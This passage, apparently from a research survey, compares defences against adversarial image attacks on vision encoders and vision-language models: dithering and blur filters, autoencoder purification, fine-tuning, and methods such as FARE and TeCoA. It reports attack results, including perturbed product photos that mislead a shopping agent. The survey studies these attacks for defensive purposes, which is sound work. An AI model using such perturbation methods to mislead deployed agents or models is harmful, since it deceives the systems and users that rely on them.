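The same filter, with the same settings, recovered most of the lost performance on all six tasks and harmed clean images less than strong diffusion did. For captioning and question answering, however, the attacks only changed the features of PaliGemma's image encoder. Attacks aimed directly at the captions or answers might have done more damage.

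Much of the protection came from blurring. Blurring alone gave 88.6 per cent accuracy under projected gradient descent, and adding dithering raised this only to 89.0 per cent. Dithering helped much more against SIA, raising accuracy from 69.7 to 79.6 per cent and mIoU from 57.5 to 64.6. But it lowered the retrieval score under attack from 75.1 to 71.7 and barely improved captioning.

Dithering reduced performance less on larger encoders. On DINOv2-L, dithering without blur gave retrieval scores of 88.6 on clean images and 88.9 under SIA, about the same as the clean, unfiltered score of 88.9. The results for larger models cover only retrieval.

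### Attackers who allow for the filter

*Dithering Defense* tests attackers who know about the dithering, but only on the four DINOv2 tasks. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attackers rounded the image during the attack but calculated the gradient as if they hadn't. In the worst case, this lowered accuracy from 79.6 to 77.3 per cent and mIoU from 64.6 to 63.2, while depth and retrieval results hardly changed.

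These small drops are weak evidence of robustness, because the attack seems to have worked badly. When the attackers rounded to three levels at every step, matching the defence, accuracy was 89.9 per cent, ten points higher than under attackers who knew nothing about the defence. The informed attackers therefore missed better perturbations that plainly existed. Rounding at every step could also spoil the attack on an encoder with no filter, where accuracy rose from 0.4 to 91.6 per cent. The description of the attack mentions the dithering but not the blur, which has an exact gradient that an attacker could easily use.

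Other simple filters have done badly once attackers optimised through them. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) put filters in front of an AI agent that chooses products on a web page. The attackers visibly altered one product photo, by up to 64/255. Attacking through the filter cut the agent's accuracy from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent with JPEG compression, from 39.6 to 12.1 per cent with added noise, and from 87.5 to 57.5 per cent with a diffusion filter. Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on dithering. Smooth perturbations would be an obvious choice, since dithering and blur both preserve an area's average brightness.

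Keeping the choice of filter secret may not help much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacks with a perturbation budget of only 4/255, computed through one diffusion filter, succeeded against other filters 80.4 per cent of the time on average. The other filters included JPEG compression and other diffusion methods. All the filters protected the same classifier, so the figure may be lower when the attacker doesn't have the classifier.

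### An autoencoder trained without the encoder

Liu and colleagues train their filter to resist attacks. It is an autoencoder, a network whose first part e compresses an image into a code and whose second part g rebuilds the image from that code. Training minimises

$$\sum_x \|g(e(x))-x\|^2+\lambda\max_{x^{adv}}\ell_{con}\big(e(x^{adv}),e(x)\big).$$

The first term keeps the rebuilt image faithful. The second is a contrastive loss that treats an attacked image and its clean original as the matching pair. Neither term uses labels or the large encoder that the filter will protect. Afterwards the developer trains a linear head on the encoder's features for the rebuilt images.

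Faithful rebuilding isn't enough by itself. Liu and colleagues construct an example in which the rebuilding error under attack is tiny and the classifier still fails, because a tiny difference is all it takes. Their theorem therefore uses the contrastive loss. For codes of length 1, an attack can raise the task's loss by at most

$$M_C\sqrt{2-2\tau\big(\ln(n+1)-L_{con}\big)},$$

where L_con is the average contrastive loss, n is the number of other codes used for comparison, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to similarity. The square root limits how far the code can move: the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and a low contrastive loss forces that similarity up. With τ = 0.5, n = 100 and L_con = 2.8, the limit is 0.43.

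The difficulty is again M_C, which depends on how sensitive the head is. The head here is everything after the code, including the large encoder, so M_C includes the sensitivity that the filter is supposed to guard against. Liu and colleagues also apply the contrastive loss to a 128-number summary of the code, while g receives the full code. The theorem explains why the training might work, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the finished system.

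In the tests, the attackers knew the whole system and computed perturbations through the autoencoder, the encoder (a large ViT-MAE) and the head. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImagenetTe, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Clean, no filter | Clean, filtered | 20-step attack, no filter | 20-step attack, filtered | AutoAttack, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
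| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 79.3% | 1.2% | 40.3% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1% | 80.1% | 4.4% | 56.6% | 18.3% |
| ImagenetTe | 96.9% | 83.8% | 21.6% | 54.8% | 60.7% |

AutoAttack should be stronger than the 20-step attack, yet accuracy was higher under AutoAttack on two of the three datasets. Only the lower figure in each row is safe to use, so accuracy under attack is at most 40, 18 and 55 per cent. These figures might fall further, since increasing the attack from 10 to 20 steps lowered the CIFAR-10 figure from 48.0 to 40.3 per cent.

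The filter can protect an encoder that was not used to train it, but there is little evidence that one filter can serve many tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset in their main tests, and every task was classification. With an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-100, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 20-step attack was only 10.8 per cent. With one trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was almost as high as with CIFAR-100's own autoencoder (55.2 per cent instead of 56.6).

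### Which tasks lose most

Even without an attack, a shared filter harms some tasks more than others. Blurring alone reduced DINOv2's classification accuracy by 4 per cent and its segmentation mIoU by 10 per cent, and raised its depth error by 24 per cent, though a rise in error isn't directly comparable with a loss of accuracy. The blur averages over nine pixels in each direction, nearly two-thirds the width of a DINOv2 patch. A classifier can still recognise a blurred cat, but a segmentation head has to find its outline, and Silva and colleagues describe depth estimation as a very fine-grained task that depends on spatial relations among pixels. Dithering to four levels without the blur left the depth error unchanged at 0.55, which supports the idea that the blur increases the error by removing detail.

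PaliGemma's results also fit this pattern. Dithering and blur lowered its score by 5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 16 on questions about numbers, where the model may have to count small objects. The yes-or-no drop is smaller partly because the model can still get some of those answers right by guessing.

Text is an extreme case. When Lin and colleagues shrank photographs to the 256 by 256 pixels that their diffusion model expects, the agent's score on questions about text in the pictures fell by 35.7 points. Filtering overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered the score by 10.8 points on average for a single filtered copy, and by 4.0 when the agent took a vote over 20 copies. Filtering only the tiles with the relevant text lowered it about as much as filtering the whole picture, and filtering only the rest caused no measurable loss. Leaving the background unfiltered therefore does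 not help, because the loss comes from filtering the regions the task depends on.

Retrieval fits this pattern less well. Blurring lowered its performance by only 3 per cent, the smallest drop of any DINOv2 task, but strong diffusion lowered it by 27 per cent. A diffusion model replaces lost detail with plausible detail, which may be worse than a blur when the task is to recognise one particular building.

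The best setting depends on the task. Under SIA, two levels with blur were best for classification, ten levels with blur for retrieval, and three levels without blur for questions about numbers. Still, using three levels with blur for every task scored at most 4.3 points below the best dithering setting for each one. Against attackers who ignore the filter, sharing one filter between tasks lowers scores much less than the filtering itself does.

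## How fine-tuning and new data change the robustness of an encoder

Most developers adapt an encoder to their own task, which can undo earlier hardening. The new images may look unlike the ones used for hardening, and fine-tuning alters the hardened weights. However, fine-tuning sometimes restores part of the robustness lost when the images changed.

### The sensitivity score on new images

Nern and colleagues measured how far an attacker could move the features of their two hardened encoders, both on the data used for hardening and on three new datasets. This sensitivity score was 1.0 for the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-100 and 1.27 for the ImageNet encoder on ImageNet. The table shows the results on the new datasets, with linear heads on frozen encoders. The attack budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder, so rows for different encoders are not comparable.

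| Hardened on | New images | Sensitivity score | Multiple of the score on the hardening data | Robust accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 42.2% | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 1.1 | 56.8% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 2.1 | 56.2% | 67% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 2.2 | 85.3% | 94% |
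| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 12 | 16% | 17% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 42 | 0% | 0% |

The ImageNet encoder has the same weights in all three of its rows, yet its features move 12 times as far on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and 42 times as far on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training makes the encoder stable around the images in the training set, but doesn't force it to be stable around different kinds of images, such as the small, blurry photographs in CIFAR-10 or the greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes in Fashion-MNIST.

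Because the score needs no labels or head, a developer can check for this problem before choosing a task. The developer measures the score on images like those the system will receive and compares it with the same encoder's score on the data used for hardening. In these six cases, the encoder had useful robustness when the score was up to about twice the original, and little or none when it was 12 or more times the original.

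Within one family of images, the score can track robust accuracy fairly closely. Nern and colleagues made six corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 with increasing amounts of noise or blur, and trained a new linear head for each. The score rose from 0.84 on the original images to 1.20 on the most blurred ones, while robust accuracy fell from 46.8 to 35.5 per cent and clean accuracy fell only from 67.3 to 63.9 per cent. When the seven versions are ranked from lowest to highest score, robust accuracy falls at every step but one.

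### What the score fails to predict

The score is a poor guide to robustness across tasks. On the CIFAR-100 encoder, Fashion-MNIST had twice CIFAR-10's score but also higher robust accuracy, because the score doesn't account for how far apart a head's classes lie.

Image size also makes the score harder to interpret. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and Nern and colleagues enlarged them to 256 pixels for the ImageNet encoder. Enlarging them only to 128 pixels lowered the score from 15.7 to 12.7 but raised robust accuracy from 16 to 57 per cent. A score of 12.7 is still ten times the ImageNet score, so a developer would have taken it as a warning of failure. At 64 pixels, the score fell further, to 8.2, but robust accuracy also fell, to 48 per cent, because clean accuracy was only 64 per cent.

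Enlarging an image may itself help the attacker. Going from 32 to 256 pixels per side turns each original pixel into a block of 64, and an attacker working on the enlarged image can change each of the 64 separately. Nern and colleagues chose the smaller budget of 1/255 for this reason. They still attribute much of the fragility to the images themselves, because the score stayed well above 1.27 even at 64 pixels per side.

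An older result suggests this fragility is not inevitable. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) also put a linear head for CIFAR-10 on a frozen encoder that had been trained to be robust on ImageNet. The resulting classifier had a robust accuracy of 22.7 per cent at a budget of 5/255, higher than the 16 per cent that Nern and colleagues measured at 1/255. However, the two encoders differ in design and training, and Shafahi and colleagues seem to treat enlarging the images as part of the network, which would let their attacker change only the original pixels.

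Hardening on unrelated images can still help against a weaker attacker. Lei and colleagues hardened ZePAD's encoders on German traffic signs and tested them on five other datasets, under attacks made on the public encoder. On the animal pictures in ANIMALS10, average accuracy under attack was 71.4 per cent, compared with 43.0 per cent without a defence and 87.1 per cent after hardening on the animal pictures. But ZePAD also gains much of its robustness from combining several encoders, so hardening on traffic signs explains only part of the improvement.

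### Freezing the encoder or fine-tuning it

Nern and colleagues then compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on clean images. The next table gives accuracies, and its "score" columns give the sensitivity score after adaptation. The attack budgets are the same as before.

| Hardened on | New task | Frozen: clean | Frozen: robust | Frozen: score | Fine-tuned: clean | Fine-tuned: robust | Fine-tuned: score |
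|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 0.98 | 94.2% | 3.9% | 8.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% | 56.2% | 2.11 | 95.1% | 40.0% | 6.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 1.05 | 90.1% | 7.5% | 6.86 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 15.8% | 15.7 | 98.6% | 38.4% | 12.6 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% | 0% | 53.2 | 95.7% | 63.5% | 9.0 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 2.7 | 93.9% | 85.8% | 3.8 |

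Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder for CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 23 points but removed nearly all the robustness. Fine-tuning the ImageNet encoder for CIFAR-10 improved both clean accuracy and robustness.

Fine-tuning probably affected the two encoders differently because their features were not equally stable beforehand. The CIFAR-100 encoder's features were already stable on CIFAR-10, so fine-tuning could make them much less robust. It raised the score ninefold, but this overstates the damage because fine-tuning also left the head with smaller weights. Multiplying the score by the length of the head's longest row of weights gives an increase of about 2.7 times. The ImageNet encoder's features were already unstable on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, so they had little robustness to lose, and training on the new images made them steadier. It probably also moved the classes further apart,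 so more predictions would stay the same when the features moved by a given amount.

A robust accuracy of 38.4 per cent at a budget of 1/255 is modest, and it would probably be far lower at the usual 8/255. The reversal therefore shows that fine-tuning can repair some of the damage from unfamiliar images, but it does not show that fine-tuning preserves robustness at the usual budget.

Nern and colleagues also tried training the head first and then fine-tuning everything. Fine-tuning then has fewer errors to correct by changing the encoder. With the ImageNet encoder, this method was the most robust on all three tasks, at 44.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 73.9 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 (1.4 per cent), though it reached 27.1 per cent on Intel Image.

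The score before adaptation did not predict robustness after fine-tuning, which is unsurprising because fine-tuning changes the features that the score measures. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score may indicate that fine-tuning is necessary. The rule is worth trying, but it is based on only two cases, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with the ImageNet encoder.

### How training on clean images removes robustness

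Shafahi and colleagues had already traced the loss of robustness to the encoder's weights. They divided an adversarially trained network into 17 blocks, reset the last few, and retrained those on clean images while keeping the rest frozen. Robustness rose slightly when they retrained only the final blocks, but dropped suddenly as they reset more of the network. The robustness evidently came mostly from stable features in the earlier blocks, which clean training didn't rebuild.

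Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a vision transformer that had not been hardened against attacks and measured its robustness throughout, using attacks with a budget of 1/255. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy reached about 90 per cent within 1,000 training steps with several methods. Robust accuracy rose to about 25 per cent at step 400, then fell to about 10 per cent by the end.

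They explain the later fall by fragile features, which help predict the labels but are easy for an attacker to change. Early in training, the model learns to use what the encoder already provides, which improves both scores. Later it gains the last few points of clean accuracy by relying more on fragile features. The fall was steeper on tasks with fine distinctions, such as telling 200 bird species apart, than on CIFAR-10.

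Their mathematical argument for this is weaker than the measurements. They model a classifier that adds up d weak features, each with mean ηy and variance 1, where y is the label (+1 or −1). If fine-tuning updates k weights, they calculate that 99 per cent accuracy requires

$$\eta\;\geq\;\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}},$$

so updating more weights would let the classifier rely on weaker, more fragile features. But full fine-tuning in this model simply doubles every weight, which can't change any prediction. The requirement should therefore stay at 2.33/√d. The formula is wrong because it counts the second copy of each feature as new, independent evidence.

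Li and colleagues also compared seven ways of adapting the encoder. They summarised each by an area that grows as a method reaches better combinations of clean and robust accuracy:

| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Bird species | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Only the head | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| BitFit | Bias terms, the constants added in each layer | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
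| LoRA | Small additions to the attention weights | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Compacter | Small added modules near the attention layers | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Linear probing was among the worst methods here, but it was the best for the CIFAR-100 encoder that Nern and colleagues tested. Both results can hold because freezing an encoder preserves whatever robustness it has, and an ordinary encoder has almost none. The area also counts good combinations reached at any point in training, including ones that a developer who trains to the end may not get.

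### Ordinary image damage follows different rules

Fine-tuning affects robustness to noise, blur and bad weather differently than it affects robustness to attacks. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested encoders that other researchers had trained to withstand these corruptions. When the encoders stayed frozen, much of the benefit carried over. Noise lowered the segmentation score on ADE20K by 49 per cent with an ordinary ResNet-50, but by only 18 and 20 per cent with two corruption-resistant versions.

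After full fine-tuning, the resistant versions kept some advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50 in detection and segmentation, but not in CIFAR-10 classification. A Swin Transformer with no special training did better than both in detection and segmentation. Yamada and Otani suggest that robustness due to a network's design survives fine-tuning better than robustness stored in its weights. This is plausible, though they compared only two designs.

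They also fine-tuned four adversarially trained encoders and concluded that adversarial training does not help robustness to corruptions transfer. Their results don't clearly support this. The encoder with the lightest adversarial training lost the largest share of its score to corruption in both detection and segmentation, so heavier adversarial training seems to have helped, though it lowered scores on clean images.

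Li and colleagues adapted models to one style of picture, such as sketches, and tested them on others. Full fine-tuning averaged 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for linear probing. Developers concerned mainly with unusual images may therefore prefer full fine-tuning, but those concerned about attackers may have good reason to keep a hardened encoder frozen.

### Attacks made on the public copy

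Fine-tuning can also look like a strong defence if the attacker has only the original encoder. Pulfer and colleagues took three unhardened encoders that learn from partly hidden images (DINOv2, MAE and MSN) and fine-tuned them for ImageNet classification. They then tested the fine-tuned encoders with perturbations computed on the public versions. They fine-tuned each encoder both fully and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to some of them, in this case only two sets of weights in each attention layer. The table gives accuracy under attack on ten ImageNet classes.

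| Encoder | Attack on the public copy | Not fine-tuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Feature-space | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | Feature-space | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | Feature-space | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| DINOv2 | Classification | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | Classification | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | Classification | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

Accuracy under perturbations computed on the public DINOv2 encoder measures how far fine-tuning has moved the encoder from the public one. After LoRA, the encoder is still so similar to the original that the same perturbations work. Full fine-tuning raises accuracy from 0.2 to 92.4 per cent because it changes the encoder enough that most of them fail. New perturbations computed on the fully fine-tuned weights might work just as well as the old ones did on the original.

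The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning on clean images did not make DINOv2 truly robust. Their fully fine-tuned transformer kept only about 10 per cent accuracy when attacked through its own weights with a perturbation limit of 1/255. Pulfer and colleagues allowed 8/255, though they also capped the total distortion. The two studies used different encoders and datasets.

The same confusion could hide a loss of robustness. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the hardened CIFAR-100 encoder for CIFAR-10, then tests it with attacks made on the version they downloaded. Many of those attacks would probably fail, and the developer might conclude that the encoder was still robust, even though its robust accuracy had fallen from 42.2 to 3.9 per cent. To measure whether robustness survives fine-tuning, a test has to use attacks made on the fine-tuned weights.

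If attackers have only the public copy of an encoder, a company that fully fine-tunes it and keeps the result private is still better protected than one that uses LoRA. The protection is weaker against classification attacks, which worked better than feature-space attacks on the fully fine-tuned MAE and MSN.

### Keeping robustness during fine-tuning

A simple way to limit the damage is to penalise fine-tuning for moving the features away from those of the hardened encoder. Shafahi and colleagues minimise

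$$L\big(h(f(x)),y\big)+\lambda\,\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2,$$

where f₀ is the original hardened encoder, f is the copy being fine-tuned, h is the head, L is the task's loss and x is a clean image with label y. The setting λ controls how strongly the penalty holds the features in place. They train only the head for the first half of the training steps and the whole network for the second half. No step needs an attacked image, so this costs far less than adversarial training.

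They tested the method by moving a CIFAR-100 encoder to CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255:

| Adaptation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |

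At λ = 0.005, the developer gains 7 points of clean accuracy and loses practically no robustness. Almost unrestricted fine-tuning gains 17 points, but the encoder loses nearly all its robustness over the last 7 or so. In a similar test, moving an encoder from half of the CIFAR-100 classes to the other half gained 5 points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

The penalty does not guarantee robustness, because it acts only on clean images. An encoder could match the original features on every training image and still produce very different features when an attacker changes an image slightly. In practice, keeping the clean features close to the originals seems to preserve much of the encoder's stability under small changes too. However, the robustness was low to begin with, and the test used only 20 steps of projected gradient descent, so a stronger attack might find a larger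 loss.

A developer could instead keep the encoder frozen and add layers to the head. When Shafahi and colleagues did this for CIFAR-100 on a hardened ImageNet encoder, one extra layer raised clean accuracy on the training images from 89 to 100 per cent but did not improve it on new images. The network stayed robust. The same experiment with an ordinary encoder shows that a weak attack can overstate robustness. Five extra layers raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from zero to 6.6 per cent, but an attack with a different loss brought it back to zero.

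### Adding robustness during fine-tuning

Recent work mostly trains on attacked images during adaptation, which can add robustness as well as preserve it. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) does this for CLIP and adds two penalties that keep the new encoder close to the original. The penalty on differences in logits mainly helps robustness carry over to other datasets, while the penalty on differences in features mainly preserves accuracy on clean images without further training.

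The logit penalty seems more powerful than the feature penalty in at least one setting. Adding it to TeCoA, an earlier method of adversarial training for CLIP, greatly improved both clean and robust accuracy on other datasets, while adding a feature penalty made little difference. But logits require a classifier, so penalizing them may do nothing for a shared encoder's performance on segmentation or depth estimation. The feature penalty's small effect with TeCoA doesn't contradict Shafahi and colleagues, who tied their encoder to one that was already robust. CLIP is not robust, and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* warns that training on its distorted features for attacked images can contaminate the encoder.

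When developers fine-tune an ordinary encoder to be robust, they usually train against full-strength attacks from the first step. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) argues that this can make the encoder adapt poorly to the new task, and proposes varying the attack strength during training instead.

A hardened encoder is not always the best starting point. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 combinations of dataset, pretrained network, loss and adaptation method, and tests each against five types of perturbation. Convolutional networks pretrained with labels on large datasets often did best, even though transformers and robustly pretrained encoders are increasingly popular. Developers who train on attacked images can add robustness that the encoder lacked. Hardening should therefore help most when developers keep the encoder frozen and use it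 on images like those it was hardened on.

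## Hardening the encoder compared with hardening each downstream model

A developer could harden each finished model for its own task, by training it on attacked images, instead of hardening the shared encoder. Each model would then learn to resist the attacks relevant to its task, but the developer would have to repeat the work for every task. A few experiments compare these two strategies directly, and others combine them.

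### One tokenizer hardened in two ways

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* has the most direct comparison. The tokenizer, TiTok, turns an image into 128 codes from a fixed list called the codebook, and later models take these codes as their input. The experimenters hardened it in two ways:

- With labels, they attached a classifier for Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet classes) and adversarially trained the tokenizer's encoder, the codebook and the classifier together, with a budget of 4/255.
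- Without labels, they trained only the tokenizer's encoder, so that its output for an attacked image stayed close to the original encoder's output for the clean one. The budget was 8/255, and the images came from ImageNet or from CC3M, a larger set of captioned images.

They then put each tokenizer into FuseLIP, a model built on the original TiTok. Given a query made of a picture and some text, FuseLIP finds the matching image. OI-Pos and OI-Crop are two tasks of this kind. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under task-specific attacks with a budget of 2/255.

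| Hardening | Imagenette: clean | Imagenette: attacked | OI-Pos: clean | OI-Pos: attacked | OI-Crop: clean | OI-Crop: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 0.0 | 69.2 | 5.4 | 71.8 | 7.4 |
| With labels, whole system | 90.6 | 79.4 | 31.8 | 21.6 | 15.2 | 9.6 |
| Without labels, ImageNet | 84.2 | 64.4 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 60.4 | 42.2 |
| Without labels, CC3M | 87.6 | 67.0 | 57.4 | 49.2 | 63.6 | 49.6 |

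Hardening the whole system gave the best results on Imagenette, its training task, but made the tokenizer nearly useless for retrieval, even on clean images. Label-free hardening lowered retrieval accuracy on clean images by 8 to 12 points but gave far more robustness.

The published table seems to contain some errors, judging by fuller results in the same paper. The label-free scores for the two retrieval tasks look swapped, and the ImageNet row matches the results for a smaller version of TiTok. The label-free Imagenette scores match FuseLIP's own, so they probably don't come from the same kind of classifier as the first two rows. These apparent errors don't change the result for retrieval. With label-free hardening on ImageNet, the larger TiTok scored 64.8 clean and 51.2 attacked on OI-Pos, and 62.0 and 48.8 on OI-Crop.

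The different training budgets don't explain the result either. At 4/255, the same budget as the labelled version, label-free hardening gave 67.2 and 46.0 on OI-Pos and 66.2 and 50.6 on OI-Crop.

The difference in training data is a more serious problem for the comparison. The labelled version was trained on only ten classes and the label-free version on all of ImageNet, so the narrow data may have done as much harm as the labels. Training the whole system also changed the codebook, but FuseLIP had been trained on the old codes. Retraining FuseLIP might recover some of the loss, but then developers could no longer swap in the tokenizer without retraining the model that uses it.

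Label-free hardening still protected much better against feature-space attacks than against task-specific ones. The experimenters hardened another tokenizer, UniTok, at 4/255 and attacked it at the same strength. Its ImageNet accuracy was 62.5 per cent under the feature-space attack but 10.5 per cent under the task-specific one. Hardening at 8/255 raised accuracy under the task-specific attack to 23.6 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 66.9 to 58.3 per cent. Kowalczuk and colleagues found the same gap with DINO, though here a larger perturbation budget in training narrowed it.

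### CLIP with and without class labels

Two ways of hardening CLIP give a fairer comparison, because both use the whole of ImageNet. Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA in 2023, which adversarially trains CLIP's image encoder f as an ImageNet classifier:

$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon} -\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(z),\,t_{y_i})}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(z),\,t_k)}}.$$

Here z is the attacked version of image xᵢ, yᵢ is the image's class, and t_k is CLIP's text vector for class k. FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, needs no classes and holds the attacked features near those of the original encoder f₀:

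$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon} \|f(z)-f_0(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

TeCoA's loss depends only on the names of the ImageNet classes, so training can distort the features that distinguish other things. It also ignores the length of the feature vector, which a language model receives. FARE's loss penalises both kinds of change. Schlarmann and colleagues prove an inequality for clean images whose proof works equally well for attacked ones. For any text vector t,

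$$|\cos(f(z),t)-\cos(f_0(x),t)|\;\leq\;\frac{2\,\|f(z)-f_0(x)\|_2}{\max(\|f(z)\|_2,\|f_0(x)\|_2)}.$$

If the original features have length 10 and an attack moves them by at most 0.2, their similarity to any text changes by at most 0.04. A class that originally led by more than 0.08 therefore stays ahead, even if its name never appeared in training.

*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines TeCoA and FARE in a method called CARE. CARE trains one copy of the encoder with each method side by side, penalises each copy for drifting from the other's output on clean images, and keeps a running average of their weights as the final encoder. In the next table, the training and attack budgets are both 4/255. The captioning (CIDEr) and question-answering scores come from LLaVA with only its image encoder replaced.

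| Encoder | Captions: clean | Captions: attacked | Questions: clean | Questions: attacked | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: attacked | 13 other datasets: clean | 13 other datasets: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 |
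| CARE | 103.6 | 40.5 | 66.3 | 34.8 | 78.1 | 47.1 | 62.2 | 34.5 |

On ImageNet, the task TeCoA trained for, it was 11 points more robust than FARE. On the 13 other datasets the two were about equally robust, and FARE was 7 points more accurate on clean images. FARE also gave better captions, with or without an attack. The pattern is the same as with the tokenizers but much milder, which suggests that narrow training data caused a good part of the tokenizer's collapse.

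CARE's results show that the two aims conflict less than the other rows suggest, although it did worse than FARE on some tasks that need fine detail. On clean images of car models, for example, its accuracy was 48.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for FARE.

FARE surprisingly protects LLaVA even though FARE's loss covers only the class token and LLaVA also uses the patch tokens. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all the tokens in the loss and saw no improvement. They didn't test attacks aimed at the patch tokens, which did more damage than class-token attacks in other experiments on ordinary CLIP.

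### Rankings that change with the training recipe

FARE looks much weaker in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, which retrained several methods on a smaller CLIP encoder (ViT-B/32) and averaged the results over 14 datasets. Training and attacks both used a perturbation budget of 1/255. The paper's own method, AdvFLYP, uses no class labels. It continues CLIP's original training, which matches images to captions, but uses attacked versions of a million web images. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR extend TeCoA.

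| Method | Clean accuracy | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not hardened | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.1% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

Here FARE kept the most clean accuracy but was 11 points less robust than TeCoA. Encoder size probably doesn't explain the gap, because Nguyen, Dong and colleagues retrained both methods on the same ViT-B/32, with a budget of 4/255 and ten attack steps, and found robust accuracies of 23.5 per cent for FARE and 23.0 for TeCoA on their 13 datasets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* used only two attack steps, and FARE may lose more robustness than TeCoA when the training attack is that weak. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), TeCoA also does better with ten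 steps and a different optimiser than with its original two-step recipe, so results reported for "TeCoA" in two papers can come from quite different encoders.

TGA-ZSR's results depend even more on how researchers train and attack it. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), which introduced the method, reported robust accuracy 23.84 points above FARE's. In the table, TGA-ZSR still leads FARE by 16 points under projected gradient descent, but its accuracy falls to almost zero under AutoAttack. This copy was probably hard to attack with gradient descent without being robust. The method may still be sound, since the copy that Nguyen, Dong and colleagues trained at 4/255 kept 23.3 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack.

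AdvFLYP's lead suggests that training on captions can help without tying an encoder to one list of classes. On ImageNet, however, PMG-AFT was more accurate under attack, at 39.4 per cent compared with AdvFLYP's 31.2. TRAG, a more recent method, also trains on captioned images. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), both TRAG and FARE were more accurate than TeCoA on clean images in nearly every classification test, and TRAG was usually the best of the three.

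### Hardening the rest of a vision-language model

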